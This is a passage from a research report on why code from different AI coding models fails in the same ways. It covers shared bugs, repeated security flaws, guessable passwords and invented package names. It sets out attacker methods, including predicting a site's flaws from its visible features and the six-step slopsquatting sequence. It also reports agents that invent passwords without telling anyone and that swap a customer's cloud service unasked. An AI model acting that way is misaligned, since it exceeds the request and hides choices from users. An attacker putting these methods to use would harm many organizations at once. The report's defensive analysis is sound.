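Nogueira and colleagues regard contest problems as close to a best case for independence, because each has a precise statement and one correct result. Real projects add vague requirements and shared dependencies, which could make failures more alike. But both experiments gave every model the same task, whereas firms word their requests differently and need code that fits different existing systems. Mistakes that every model makes in an exercise could therefore be less widespread in practice. Prompting style had a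 tiny effect, which is some evidence against this, though all three styles contained the same problem statement. Nogueira and colleagues also removed problems that most programs got right or most got wrong, leaving moderately hard ones. An overlap score from these is weak evidence about routine requests, on which a model may almost never fail.

Several of the twelve models were small or old, and Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest ones, partly because of cost. Ron and colleagues used more capable models but only one program from each configuration. If stronger models' mistakes overlap less, the contest study overstates the dependence among the tools firms now pay for.

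The main limitation is that both experiments studied complete programs rather than changes to live systems, which have to fit existing code and pass the project's own tests and review. Neither experiment provides evidence of a failure at an organization. They support the first of the five conditions for simultaneous failure, that the same defect appears repeatedly, and extend the evidence for it from one model to several.

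### Why the outputs converge

The oldest explanation is that some tasks are hard, which in Eckhardt and Lee's model is enough to make separate programs fail together. It fits the circumcircle error well, because the specification is clear but the shortcut is tempting. Difficulty can't be the only cause, though, because two programs from the same coding model would then share no more errors than two from different models, and in the contest study they clearly shared more.

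Overlapping training text is the most commonly suggested cause of shared mistakes. If the public code that models share often contains a mistake, they may all reproduce it. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* notes that bugs in generated code often resemble common human errors, as we would expect if this were the cause. Thomas (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a message to a system safety mailing list, raises the possibility that models are like programmers who make similar oversights because they were taught similarly. Similar teaching doesn't obviously explain the 1986 experiment, since Knight and Leveson described their students' backgrounds as diverse and found common faults across both universities. A direct test would train models on separate bodies of code and compare their failures. None of the studies here did that, so this cause remains a plausible conjecture.

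Similar post-training may add to the effect. After a model has learned from text, its developer trains it further, often using people's ratings of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback). *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that this further training could push models from different companies towards the same habits. It reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. It lists overlapping data, similar post-training and similar architecture as possible reasons, but tests none of them. Forecasters working independently would also share many errors, because an unexpected event surprises most of them.

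There is more evidence about how post-training affects a single model. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Wu and others, which found that a model's code varied less than the code in its training data, and that human-feedback training reduced the variety further. The experiment did not test whether two companies' models become more alike.

Sampling is the cause with the most direct support, again within a single model. A coding model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and usually picks one of the most likely. If its most likely answer is wrong, most customers who make the same request will get the same wrong answer. *VerilogMonkey* (2025) shows an extreme case in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. On one problem, every attempt produced identical incorrect output, and on another, all the attempts amounted to three variants. *Coding Triangle* (2025)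 found that a model's repeated attempts contained similar mistakes, while solutions submitted by people had a wider range of errors. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025), models' errors clustered more tightly than human errors.

More randomness does not easily fix the lack of variety in models' answers. Kim and colleagues report that it persisted when Wu and others changed the sampling settings and the prompts. Sampling also can't explain why two companies' models agree unless their most likely answers already coincide, which points back to training. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) found that different models' answers often don't coincide. The hard errors left after its filtering generally arose when one model settled on a single wrong interpretation of the task, and different models tended to disagree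 in those cases.

Ambiguity in the specification is one cause of shared mistakes that any customer can address. Two programs that Gemini wrote for the anti-missile task may be an example. The specification leaves open which of two equivalent ways of measuring an angle to use, and the two can give different results under the task's rounding rules. Ron and colleagues classify this as a weakness of the specification. Knight and Leveson, who had revised the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities, insisted that none of the common faults in their own experiment came from ambiguity. Shape of Code notes that people often blame the shared specification for common mistakes, but its author knows of no published study that has tested how much it contributes.

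*Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors* reports that rewriting a handful of ambiguous tasks in a standard set of programming exercises made the model more accurate and more confident. Clearer requests would probably prevent some shared misreadings, but programs from different models still failed the same tests on the contest problems, which were already stated precisely.

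## Security flaws and insecure defaults that models repeat

The programs in the earlier experiments failed by giving wrong answers, but a program with a security flaw can work correctly for every ordinary user and fail only when someone attacks it. Repeating the same flaw across many systems is especially harmful because an attacker chooses which systems to try and can use one method on all of them.

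A flaw that only 5% of sites share can still be well worth an attacker's time to find. Suppose finding a way into one site takes 100 hours, and trying a known method on another takes a minute. If each of a thousand sites has a different flaw, every break-in takes about 100 hours. If 50 of the sites share a flaw, the attacker spends 100 hours finding it and about 17 hours trying it on all thousand sites, or less than two and a half hours per break-in.

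### Predicting hidden flaws from visible features

Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider could guess a site's hidden flaws from its visible features. If a coding model usually writes file uploads in the same unsafe way, an upload button on a site built with that model is a clue that the site has that flaw. The researchers built a Feature-Security Table for each of six models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Cursor's Composer and xAI's Grok Code), listing the flaws the model tends to produce with each feature.

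To build a table, the researchers had the model write a set of practice applications and scanned the code with CodeQL and Semgrep. These scanners use rules that each describe a code pattern that usually indicates a flaw, such as a login page with no limit on the number of attempts. A labelling program then matched each finding to one of 59 visible actions, such as logging in, searching or paying, mainly using the names of nearby functions and web addresses. The table includes only rules whose findings were matched to the same action at least three times.

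Some rules turn up in almost every feature, so ranking them by raw counts would give nearly the same list each time. Kordonsky and colleagues instead divide a rule's share of the findings for one feature by its share of all findings, then divide that ratio by 1 + 0.8U, where U is the number of times the rule already appears in the table. For example, a rule that makes up 5% of all findings but 20% of login findings has a ratio of 4. If it already appears once in the table, its score falls to 4/1.8, or about 2.2. If it appears five times, its score falls to 0.8.

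To use the table, a user lists a site's visible features and looks up the flaws for each. The combined list averages 4.86 CodeQL rules and 8.03 Semgrep rules per site, out of more than 300 and 5,000 respectively. The user has to know or work out which model wrote the site, but doesn't need to see the site's code.

Nobody has to build a new table for each site. Accuracy levelled off after around 20 practice applications, and the study's main set of 900 cost $419.40 in subscription and usage fees.

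### How often the predictions were right

The study covered 1,050 programs. Models generated 900 of them from WebGenBench, a collection of requests for complete web applications. These 900 programs covered five domains: online shops, internal business tools, social media, blogs and dashboards. For each model and domain, five requests, each worded five ways, produced 25 practice programs, and five other requests produced one test program each. The remaining 150 programs came from a collection of smaller applications.

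A prediction counted as a hit if at least one predicted rule matched a scanner finding in the test program. The tables' predictions hit on 69.4% of test programs with CodeQL and 72.5% with Semgrep. Random lists of the same length, drawn from the rules the tables could contain, hit on 10.1% and 20.3%.

Anyone who knows that small sites often lack limits on login attempts would beat random guessing, so Kordonsky and colleagues removed the three most frequent rules from both the predictions and the scanner findings. With Semgrep, the tables still had a hit for 63.6% of the programs with remaining findings, compared with 18.3% for random lists. The predictions evidently don't depend on only a few very common flaws.

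A hit means only that the scanner reported a predicted kind of flaw, not that anyone demonstrated a break-in. When the researchers checked a random sample by hand, 82% of CodeQL's findings and 74% of Semgrep's were real insecure patterns. Many predicted rules matched nothing in the program. The share that matched was highest for Gemini 3 Pro, at 54.4%, followed by GPT-5.2, at 36.2%.

Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) gives a much less favourable picture of scanners. Its author checked a few dozen of the most serious alerts from scans of more than 20,000 generated applications, and only a handful were real. The two checks covered different scanners and different selections of alerts, which may explain some of the disagreement. False alarms can also repeat, so if a model often writes a harmless piece of code that a scanner flags as a flaw, the table will correctly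 predict the false alarm.

The study's summary table gives higher hit rates than its text, averaging 76.7% with CodeQL and 81.4% with Semgrep across the six models. Part of the difference arises because the table weights domains equally, while the text weights programs equally. For example, if one domain has a single program that is a hit and another has three hits in five programs, the average of the two domain rates is 80%, but the rate across all six programs is only 67%.

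Judging by the published confidence intervals, the pooled figures probably cover about 98 of the 150 test programs with CodeQL and 120 with Semgrep. The others presumably had no scanner findings to predict.

Weighting explains nearly all of the gap for CodeQL, but not for Semgrep. Each model has at most five test programs per domain, so the detailed results allow at most 25 Semgrep misses, but a 72.5% hit rate on 120 programs means 33 misses. Quoting the lower figures seems safer. If the missing programs had no findings, the tables correctly predicted a finding in about 45% of all 150 test programs with CodeQL and 58% with Semgrep.

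### Habits of the model and habits of the task

Kordonsky and colleagues argue that a model repeats many of these flaws whatever kind of application it is writing. Part of their evidence is a cross-domain test, which left one domain out of the practice set. The average hit rate, calculated as in the summary table, fell only from 76.7% to 73.1% with CodeQL and from 81.4% to 79.4% with Semgrep. GPT-5.2 had the highest cross-domain rate with CodeQL (80.92%) and Claude Opus 4.5 the highest with Semgrep (85.67%).

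The detailed cross-domain results are odd, however. In the ordinary test, internal tools had the lowest or joint-lowest CodeQL hit rate for every model, at between 25% and 60%. When the practice set contained no internal tools, their rates were between 80% and 90%. Leaving internal tools out of the practice set should not make the table better at predicting their flaws. The results would make sense if the cross-domain figure for internal tools came from the other four domains. For Claude Opus 4.5, pooling the ordinary results from the other four domains exactly reproduces the cross-domain CodeQL figure for each of the five domains. If the figures were calculated this way, they are weak evidence that habits carry over from one domain to another.

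The same flaw also recurs with the same feature in programs from different domains. Averaged over the models, 36% of the pairs of feature and flaw found in a domain appeared in more than one program from that domain, while 54% appeared in at least one program from another domain. If flaws came mainly from the subject of the request, one might expect them to recur mostly within a domain. Kordonsky and colleagues take the higher figure across domains as a sign that the flaws come from the model.

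But a flaw has many more chances to recur across domains than within one. Each model wrote 30 programs in each domain, so a flaw in one shop could recur in 29 other shops or in 120 programs of other kinds. If a flaw appeared at random in 2% of shops and 1% of other programs, it would have a 44% chance of recurring in at least one other shop and a 70% chance of recurring in at least one program of another kind. The gap also reverses in three of the 30 combinations of model and domain. Still, the 54% indicates that many flaws occur in more than one kind of application.

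Better evidence about the model's role comes from a test in which Kordonsky and colleagues looked up each program in a table for a different model. The average share of a program's Semgrep findings that the table predicted fell by 16.4 percentage points, or by a factor of 1.36, which implies a fall from about 62% to 46%. So models do have their own habits, but the wrong table still predicted nearly three quarters as much as the right one, and much of what the tables predict must be common to several models. The loss varied between models and was largest for Grok, at 25.7 points.

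Even a single model repeats only a minority of its flaws when a request is reworded. Across five programs, each written from a different wording of the same request, the share of feature-and-flaw pairs that appeared more than once ranged from 12% for Grok to 36% for Composer. An attacker who wants to reuse a method would therefore look for the flaws that recur.

Some of the recurring flaws are insecure defaults. The published tables for five of the six models list missing rate limits, which cap how often a visitor can repeat an action such as guessing a password. The tables for five models, though not the same five, list debug mode left on in Flask, a tool for building websites in Python. Debug mode helps programmers find errors, but it can expose a site's internal workings to visitors.

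### Three models given the same office tasks

In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) compared scripts written by ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google's Gemini for three tasks that an office worker might request: collecting product prices from a website, emailing a list of people, and sorting new files into folders. Each model received the same requests and wrote one script per task, for a total of nine scripts.

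Claude Code reviewed the scripts and merged duplicate findings, which left 17 classes of flaw. Nine appeared in code from all three models, and 14 in code from at least two. Every price collector, for example, accepted any web address without checking whether it led to a private system inside the company. Every file sorter used the folder names in its settings file without checking them.

Kahn and Hastings conclude that the risk comes from the type of task rather than the model, so switching models would not remove it. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that programmers working separately fail on the same inputs because some inputs are hard for everyone. The flaws may also come partly from what requests leave out. For example, someone might ask for a script that collects prices from any address the user enters without saying which addresses should be off limits.

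The evidence that the models' code is similarly secure overall is weak, though. Kahn and Hastings told the reviewer to list no more than five flaws per script, and it listed exactly five for each of the nine. Each model therefore had 15 findings before duplicates were merged, however good or bad its code was. That limit may be the main reason the models' total severity scores differ by less than 10%. Nobody confirmed the flaws by hand, and a second run of the same requests might have produced different ones. The overlap between models is more informative, because the limit did not force the reviewer to pick the same five flaws each time.

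Earlier tools had many of the same problems. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) tested seven of them, including Claude 3 and GPT-4o, on 81 Python requests that invite certain classes of flaw. All seven produced vulnerable code, and most of the flaws were high or critical in severity. But the tools didn't always fail on the same requests. When asked for a page that displays images, Gemini wrote code that could also send visitors files from outside the image folder, while IBM's watsonx used a function that prevents this.

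Models can also share the same typical flaws but produce them at very different rates, so the choice of model can change how many firms are exposed. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) cites a study by Yan and others in which between 9.8% and 42.1% of the generated code was vulnerable, depending on the model. If a thousand firms each generated one program, about 98 programs would be vulnerable at the lowest rate and 421 at the highest.

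### Placeholder secrets

Configuration needs separate attention because a bad setting often doesn't change how a program behaves in ordinary use. The sample key in the opening example is one such setting.

Invicti, which sells a security scanner, found this mistake in real model output. It asked models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for "production-ready" web applications, varying the theme, the programming tools and the models' randomness settings. Of the 20,656 applications, 1,182 (5.7%) contained the same placeholder secret. Several models used it, and each model also had its own set of secrets that it often repeated. The secrets appeared in places such as configuration files that hold database passwords and the keys for signing login tokens.

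At that rate, about 57 of the thousand firms in the opening example would receive the same placeholder, compared with the 600 assumed there. The number of exposed firms could be lower, because some would replace the placeholder before publishing and others may have it where it does no harm. It could also be higher, because 5.7% counts only one phrase. An attacker could try a list of common secrets, which would expose any site whose key is on it. A single model's most frequent secret could also be much more common than 5.7%.

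Some applications also came with default accounts whose email address and password were easy to guess. The same credentials recurred across applications, and the most common ones differed by model. A default account can be worse than a known signing key, since anyone who knows the credentials can log in directly.

Invicti's author thinks that models copy these values from the many examples in their training code. This is plausible because tutorials need keys that readers can recognize as placeholders, but the analysis did not test it. The author was also surprised by how rarely the larger models made some classic mistakes, such as letting a visitor's input alter a database command. If that pattern holds, the code may be improving faster than the settings that come with it. Invicti has since added the common secrets to its scanner, so defenders can also use the list to find weak sites.

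### Passwords that only look random

A password that a model makes up can look random and still be common, which makes it harder to spot than a placeholder, which usually looks like one. For *Vibe Password Generation*, a report by the AI security company Irregular, researchers asked several models for a password 50 times each, in a new conversation every time. Claude Opus 4.6 gave only 30 different passwords, and one of them came up 18 times. KeePass, a popular password manager, rated a password from the same model as excellent.

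If 36% of requests produce the same password, two customers who ask independently will both receive it about 13% of the time. Among ten such customers, the chance that at least two will receive it is 92%. The other models in the test repeated patterns more often than complete passwords. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's suggestions began with the same letter, and 41 of Gemini 3 Flash's 50 began with K or k.

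Models repeat passwords because of the same sampling process that makes them repeat other mistakes, whereas a secure password generator makes every character equally likely. Increasing the randomness of the sampling helped little. At the highest setting available for Claude Opus 4.6, the most common password still came up twice in ten attempts.

Password strength is measured in bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of guesses needed. SC Media's *AI-generated passwords pose security risks due to predictable patterns* reports that Irregular estimated the strength of the models' passwords at 20 to 27 bits, compared with 98 to 120 bits for random ones. Twenty bits correspond to about a million guesses and 27 bits to about 134 million. But when many organizations use the same model, its most common password matters more than this estimate. An attacker who tried Claude Opus 4.6's most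 common password first would have been right in 36% of the trials.

People can avoid the problem by using a password manager, but a coding agent may choose a password without telling anyone. Agents can run a proper random generator. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually did so when asked to "generate" a password, but tended to make one up when asked to "suggest" one. Irregular also found agent-invented passwords in configuration files, including the settings for a database. Some agents often used a properly random password when asked for a "secure" database server, but could make one up when the request left out that word.

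No one has established how many live systems use such passwords. Gizmodo reports that Irregular found the common patterns by searching GitHub and technical documents, so they have at least reached published files. The 36% figure comes from direct requests to one model in a chat, so it isn't an estimate for database passwords in general. A shared database password may be useless to an outsider if the database accepts connections only from the company's own network.

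### Database rules and cloud settings

The best-known case of insecure configuration involves Lovable, a service that builds websites from written descriptions. Many websites let a visitor's browser request data directly from the database. Rules on each table, called row-level security, control which rows a visitor can read or change. If the rules are missing or too loose, a site can look normal while its data is open to everyone.

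NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, an entry in the US government's catalogue of known vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in sites that Lovable generated up to 15 April 2025. The flaw let people read or alter the sites' database tables without logging in. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Neither entry gives the number of affected sites, so we can't calculate from them how common the flaw was.

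For simultaneous failure, the severity score matters less than whether one method works on many sites. GCVE (2025), another vulnerability catalogue, includes an assessment from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that classifies the flaw as automatable, meaning an attacker could use a program to attack one site after another. In June 2025, CISA recorded a working demonstration but no active attacks.

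Lovable disputes the CVE entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* blames the platform for using insecure defaults and failing to check the access rules properly. Pluto Security adds that similar mistakes remain common on AI app-building platforms.

The dispute matters for repair because a platform can change its default for every new site at once, but existing sites belong to separate customers, who may not know that their rules are wrong. If Pluto Security is right about the cause, the case is partly one of copying, because a single platform's defaults shaped all the sites. That makes it weaker evidence about what coding models do when they work independently for different organizations.

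Much less is known about generated cloud permissions and container settings. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run, and its settings control what the program can reach on the host machine. Kordonsky and colleagues' recurring Semgrep findings include unnecessary privileges, hardcoded passwords and settings that let other websites request data too freely. But the researchers do not report separate rates for configuration files, and they tested web applications, not whole cloud systems. A useful test would have several models set up the same storage service or container, and count how often each one gives access to people or programs that don't need it. Until someone does this, the evidence on placeholder secrets is a poor guide to cloud settings in general, because permissions depend much more on the particular system.

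### Evidence from published software

The flaw rates above come from applications that researchers asked models to write. Counts from published software are harder to interpret. SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws* reports 434 exploitable flaws in AI-generated applications, with denial of service, faulty authorization and exposed secrets among the most common. This total doesn't show how often any one flaw recurs. It would be about the same for 43 applications with ten flaws each, none shared, as for 434 applications with the same single flaw, but an attacker could reuse a method only in the second case.

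Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar tracks vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced into published software. Like the counts of agents' public output, it is biased towards tools that sign their commits, so it can overstate Claude Code's share of the vulnerabilities.

Public vulnerability catalogues also mostly cover widely used products. A private login page with a placeholder key would rarely get an entry, so a thousand such pages could share the flaw without appearing in any catalogue.

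## Dependencies that models invent or choose again and again

Everyone who installs a package gets the same files, whereas the thousand login pages were each written separately. If a model writes one package name into a thousand projects, whoever controls that package may be able to run code in all of them. The package may be a real one that the model recommends to nearly everyone, or the model may have made up the name.

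A package hallucination is a package name that a model makes up. If no package with that name exists, the installation stops with an error and little harm is done. The danger comes from slopsquatting, in which someone registers a name that models tend to invent, so that people or agents who follow a model's advice install that person's code.

### From an invented name to an installed package

Suppose that coding models often answer a request for a program that turns bank statements into spreadsheets by naming a package that does not exist. An attack then takes six steps:

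1. An attacker gives one or more models many ordinary programming requests and notes which package names in the answers are missing from the registry.
2. The attacker uploads a harmful package under one of those names.
3. Later, a developer at another organization asks for a similar program.
4. The model writes the same name again.
5. The developer, or an agent working for the developer, installs the package, and the registry delivers the attacker's files.
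6. The attacker's code runs on the developer's machine.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, describes this sequence and puts the cost of searching five models for invented names at about $1,160. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm for free, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first package. The attacker doesn't need to contact the victim or break into the model provider. But the attack works only if the model invents the same name repeatedly, because otherwise nobody would request the package the attacker had registered.

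A developer who gets an error for a missing package will usually replace the package, so few finished programs should depend on an unregistered name. The people most at risk are those who ask a model for code after an attacker has registered the name, and they install the package at different times. The attacker could still hit many of them on the same day by publishing something harmless, waiting for many projects to adopt it, and then releasing a harmful update.

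Checking that a package exists does not help once an attacker has registered it. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) point out in *Package Hallucinations* that the name will then pass the check and the package will install. The attacker can also add convincing documentation to mislead a developer who looks more closely.

### Sixteen models in 2024

The same team's main study, *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), provides a baseline for how often this happens. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Half the requests came from questions on the programming site Stack Overflow and half from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers identified the packages the code needed by looking for install commands and asking the models, then compared the names with complete lists from PyPI and npm.

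Of 2.23 million package mentions, 19.7% referred to packages that did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open-source ones. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names.

To test repetition, the team picked 500 requests that had produced an invented name and made each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the requests and never for 39%. An attacker can therefore find the names that recur reliably by repeating a request a few times. But the test reused the exact wording of each request. Real customers phrase their requests differently, so they would probably receive the same name less often.

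Although the 16 models included several versions from the same families, 81% of the distinct names came from only one model each. But this percentage gives a name that appeared once as much weight as one that appeared hundreds of times. An attacker would care more about the common names, and those could be the ones that several models share.

Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package's name, so most were not simple misspellings, and an attacker would have to query the models to find those. Confusion between languages also caused errors, since 8.7% of the invented Python names belonged to real JavaScript packages.

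Random sampling explains only some of the invented packages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named under ordinary settings. When the models always chose the most likely next piece of text, the rate was still 19.3%. With that setting, everyone who sends the same request to the same model should get the same invented package.

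### Five newer models in 2026

Churilov repeated the 2024 study in April 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model answered each of the original requests once, for a total of 199,840 answers. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces the widely repeated figures in earlier versions, which included many correct lines of code as inventions. In Python, the name a program imports can differ from the package's name in the registry. For example, a program that imports "cv2" needs the package "opencv-python".

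For the new version, Churilov checked the names against the live registries. A name counted as missing only if two separate checks failed to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Names that someone registered after the model wrote them still counted as inventions.

Invented packages made up between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of package mentions. The best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%, so the best rate had not improved in two years. At least the best open-source models had caught up, since DeepSeek's rate was 4.80%.

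However, the comparison between years is rough. Churilov took names from install commands and import lines, while Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the models for lists. The 2024 study recorded nearly four packages per answer, while Churilov's rates and counts imply about 0.7. A model may invent more names when asked for a list than when writing a program. The requests had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

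The rate depends heavily on what people ask for. Across Churilov's five models, it was 2% to 3% for the two sets of Stack Overflow questions and around 5% for the two sets based on package descriptions. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested models that run on a user's own computer and found rates of 0% to 10% on routine tasks, but 40% to 73% on requests designed to make the models invent a dependency.

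### Names that all five models invented

To compare two models' lists of invented names, Churilov divided the number of names on both lists by the number of distinct names across the two. The result is 0 if the lists have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. The average over all pairs was 0.219. At that score, two models that each invented 100 names would share about 36. The highest overlap was 0.342, between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. The two Claude models scored 0.176, below the average, even though the same company makes both.

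Each model answered each request only once, so it is hard to tell how far 0.219 is from the overlap between two lists that the same model produces for the same request. The 2024 repetition test suggests that two such lists would be far from identical.

All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These names make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct names in the study but 42% of the invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363). Some of this concentration follows from the definition, since a name must appear at least five times for all five models to have invented it. But the shared names appeared 26 times on average, while the others appeared fewer than twice. Most distinct names may well come from only one model, as in 2024, but a developer who receives an invented name has a substantial chance of receiving one that other models also invent.

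An attacker who registered one of these names could reach customers of four companies, but fairly few customers would see any given name. A typical shared name appeared about once in 7,700 answers. If each of the thousand firms made a hundred similar requests, they would receive that name about 13 times in total. If an attacker held all 104 names, those names would appear in the firms' answers about 1,350 times.

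No attacker could register all 104 names, because four of the npm names are in a namespace that belongs to an existing project. PyPI also refuses some names, although Churilov has no current count of how many of the 88 PyPI names it would refuse. More than half of the shared names are one character away from a registered package, so a registry or a careful reviewer might recognize them as misspellings.

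Churilov suggests two reasons why models from different companies settle on the same wrong name. Tutorials may refer to a package by an informal name, which every model then learns. Models may also extend a naming pattern to packages that don't follow it. Both are plausible, but the study did not test either.

### How often someone registers an invented name

By November 2026, about six months after the models wrote the 2,282 names, someone had registered 25 of them, or about 1.1%. At least one of the packages contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders who registered the names to keep attackers from using them.

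An accident let Churilov examine whether publishing such names encourages attackers. A day after Churilov privately reported the shared names to PyPI's security team and a security company, the full list went online by mistake and stayed there until November. Churilov compared 87 of the published names with 101 similar names that had never been public. Two of the unpublished names had been registered, but none of the 87 published ones had.

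Publishing the list had no detectable effect, but the test could detect only a very large one, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. The confidence interval excludes an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points, but it does not rule out a rise from 1% to 3.5%. People downloaded the archived list only 20 times, and a list that attracted more attention might have a different effect.

The models also suggested at least 23 names that had been used for malicious packages, 13 on npm and ten on PyPI, even though the registries had already removed those packages. The original attackers may not have been targeting users of coding models, since criminals have long registered names that resemble popular packages. A new attacker can't register the 13 npm names, because npm has put harmless placeholders under them.

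The main gap in this single-author preprint is that it leaves out agents that look packages up. An agent that tries to install a missing package sees the error and can choose another, so its finished work should contain fewer invented names. In the eight-model test described above, giving the models relevant reference material before they answered cut the rate from 24.7% to 11.5%. But an agent that only checks whether a package installs would have no reason to reject a name that an attacker had already registered.

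### Repeated suggestions and copied instructions

In two well-known cases, many people or projects used a package name that nobody had registered. In one case models kept suggesting the name, and in the other people copied a file.

The AI model host Hugging Face offers a tool called huggingface-cli, which comes in a package with a different name. Models repeatedly told people to install "huggingface-cli", a package that did not exist on PyPI. In December 2023, security researcher Bar Lanyado uploaded an empty package under that name. He also uploaded a package with a meaningless name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. Lanyado reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that the empty package had more than 30,000 genuine downloads in three months.

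The number of downloads is uncertain. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives more than 15,000 for about the same period and notes that it is unclear whether they resulted from generated code. The package with the meaningless name could reveal downloads by scanners, but not by people guessing a package name, because nobody would type that name by accident. A person who knew the tool might easily guess that its package had the same name. There is good evidence that models repeated the mistake and that many computers downloaded the package, but much less evidence that the models' mistake caused most of the downloads.

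Copying also contributed. The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024) reports that the installation instructions for one of Alibaba's research projects included the wrong command, so anyone who followed them would have installed Lanyado's package without consulting a model.

Copying explains almost all of the react-codeshift case. Eriksen (2026), in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, found instructions to run this nonexistent npm package in 237 GitHub repositories. The instructions were in "skill" files, which tell an agent how to do a certain kind of task. Eriksen traced them all to a single commit from October 2025, which added 47 generated skills to one repository with no sign of human review. About a hundred of the 237 repositories were forks (users' own copies of a whole repository) that kept the file in its original place. One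 user had copied it into more than 30 repositories, and someone had translated it into Japanese.

The name looks like a blend of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Aikido, the security company that published Eriksen's findings, later said that a model probably invented the name, but that this was a guess. Even if the guess is right, a model needed to invent the name only once, so the 237 repositories don't show how often a model would invent it again.

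Eriksen registered the name in January 2026 before an attacker could, and nobody was harmed. The package had about 74 downloads on its first day, mostly from scanners, and then one to four a day. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the skill files. That seems reasonable, because such packages usually get no downloads after the first day, but the counts don't show who made them.

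Copies of a name share a history and often the same text, so a search can find them and their owners can correct them. A name that models keep producing turns up in unrelated projects, and will continue to appear after every known reference is removed. The best test for whether a name was copied or produced again is to give the original task to several models in new conversations and see whether they produce it. In either case, one person can protect everybody at once by registering the name, as Lanyado and Eriksen did.

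People also make this kind of mistake without a model. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following a software project's documentation and finding that the package it named did not exist.

### The same few libraries

A model can avoid inventing names by recommending only well-known packages. In the 2024 study, the models that named fewer different packages also invented names least often. But this could make correlated failures more likely if it leads more organizations to depend on the same packages.

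*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) measured this tendency in eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers gave each model 525 Python tasks, three times each. All eight used the same three libraries (the ready-made code that packages contain) most: NumPy for calculations, pandas for tables of data and Matplotlib for charts. They also used NumPy when it wasn't needed, including it in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it.

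Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks, which the researchers take as a sign of low diversity. The reference solutions used only 34, which weakens that inference because the tasks may not have required many more.

Requests to start a new project give better evidence because the model had a free choice. Each of eight models wrote the first code for a database project 100 times. Seven used the SQLAlchemy library every time, and the other used it 99 times. For a deep-learning project, each model was also fairly consistent, but the models differed in which library they chose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always used PyTorch, Mistral's model always used Keras, and GPT-4o-mini used TensorFlow 97% of the time. A firm that switched from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to either of the other two would have reduced its exposure to a flaw in PyTorch but not to one in SQLAlchemy.

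How much this widens the reach of a bad package depends on what people would have chosen otherwise. If 600 of the thousand firms would have picked SQLAlchemy anyway and models raise that to 990, a flaw in it reaches 65% more firms. If only 100 would have picked it, the flaw reaches almost ten times as many. Twist and colleagues did not compare the models with developers starting the same projects, so we can't tell from their results which case is closer to the truth. Popular libraries also tend to have more people looking for flaws, which could offset some of the added reach.

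Later studies extend the finding to hosted services. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites work by Zhang and others in which models favoured particular cloud providers and sometimes, without being asked, replaced the service a customer's code already used. An outage at a favoured provider would then affect more customers.

Agents appear to be less uniform in their choice of libraries when they work on real projects. Twist and Zhang (2025) examined 26,760 pull requests in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* and found a surprisingly diverse set of libraries. Agents used libraries in 29.5% of the pull requests but added a new dependency in only 1.3%. In an existing project, someone has usually chosen the libraries already, so the agent's preferences have little effect. Those preferences matter more in new projects, where Robbes and colleagues found the most signs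 of agents.

### Outdated and vulnerable versions

Two projects that use the same package may still have different flaws if they use different versions. When a model writes a version number without looking it up, it presumably tends to choose one that was common in its training text, and newer versions may have come out since. If many customers receive the same old version, they all receive its known flaws.

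*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) compared the dependency versions that agents and people chose in public pull requests. Agents chose a version with a known vulnerability 2.5% of the time (924 cases), compared with 1.6% for people (659 cases). In 86.58% of these cases, a corrected version already existed when the pull request was opened.

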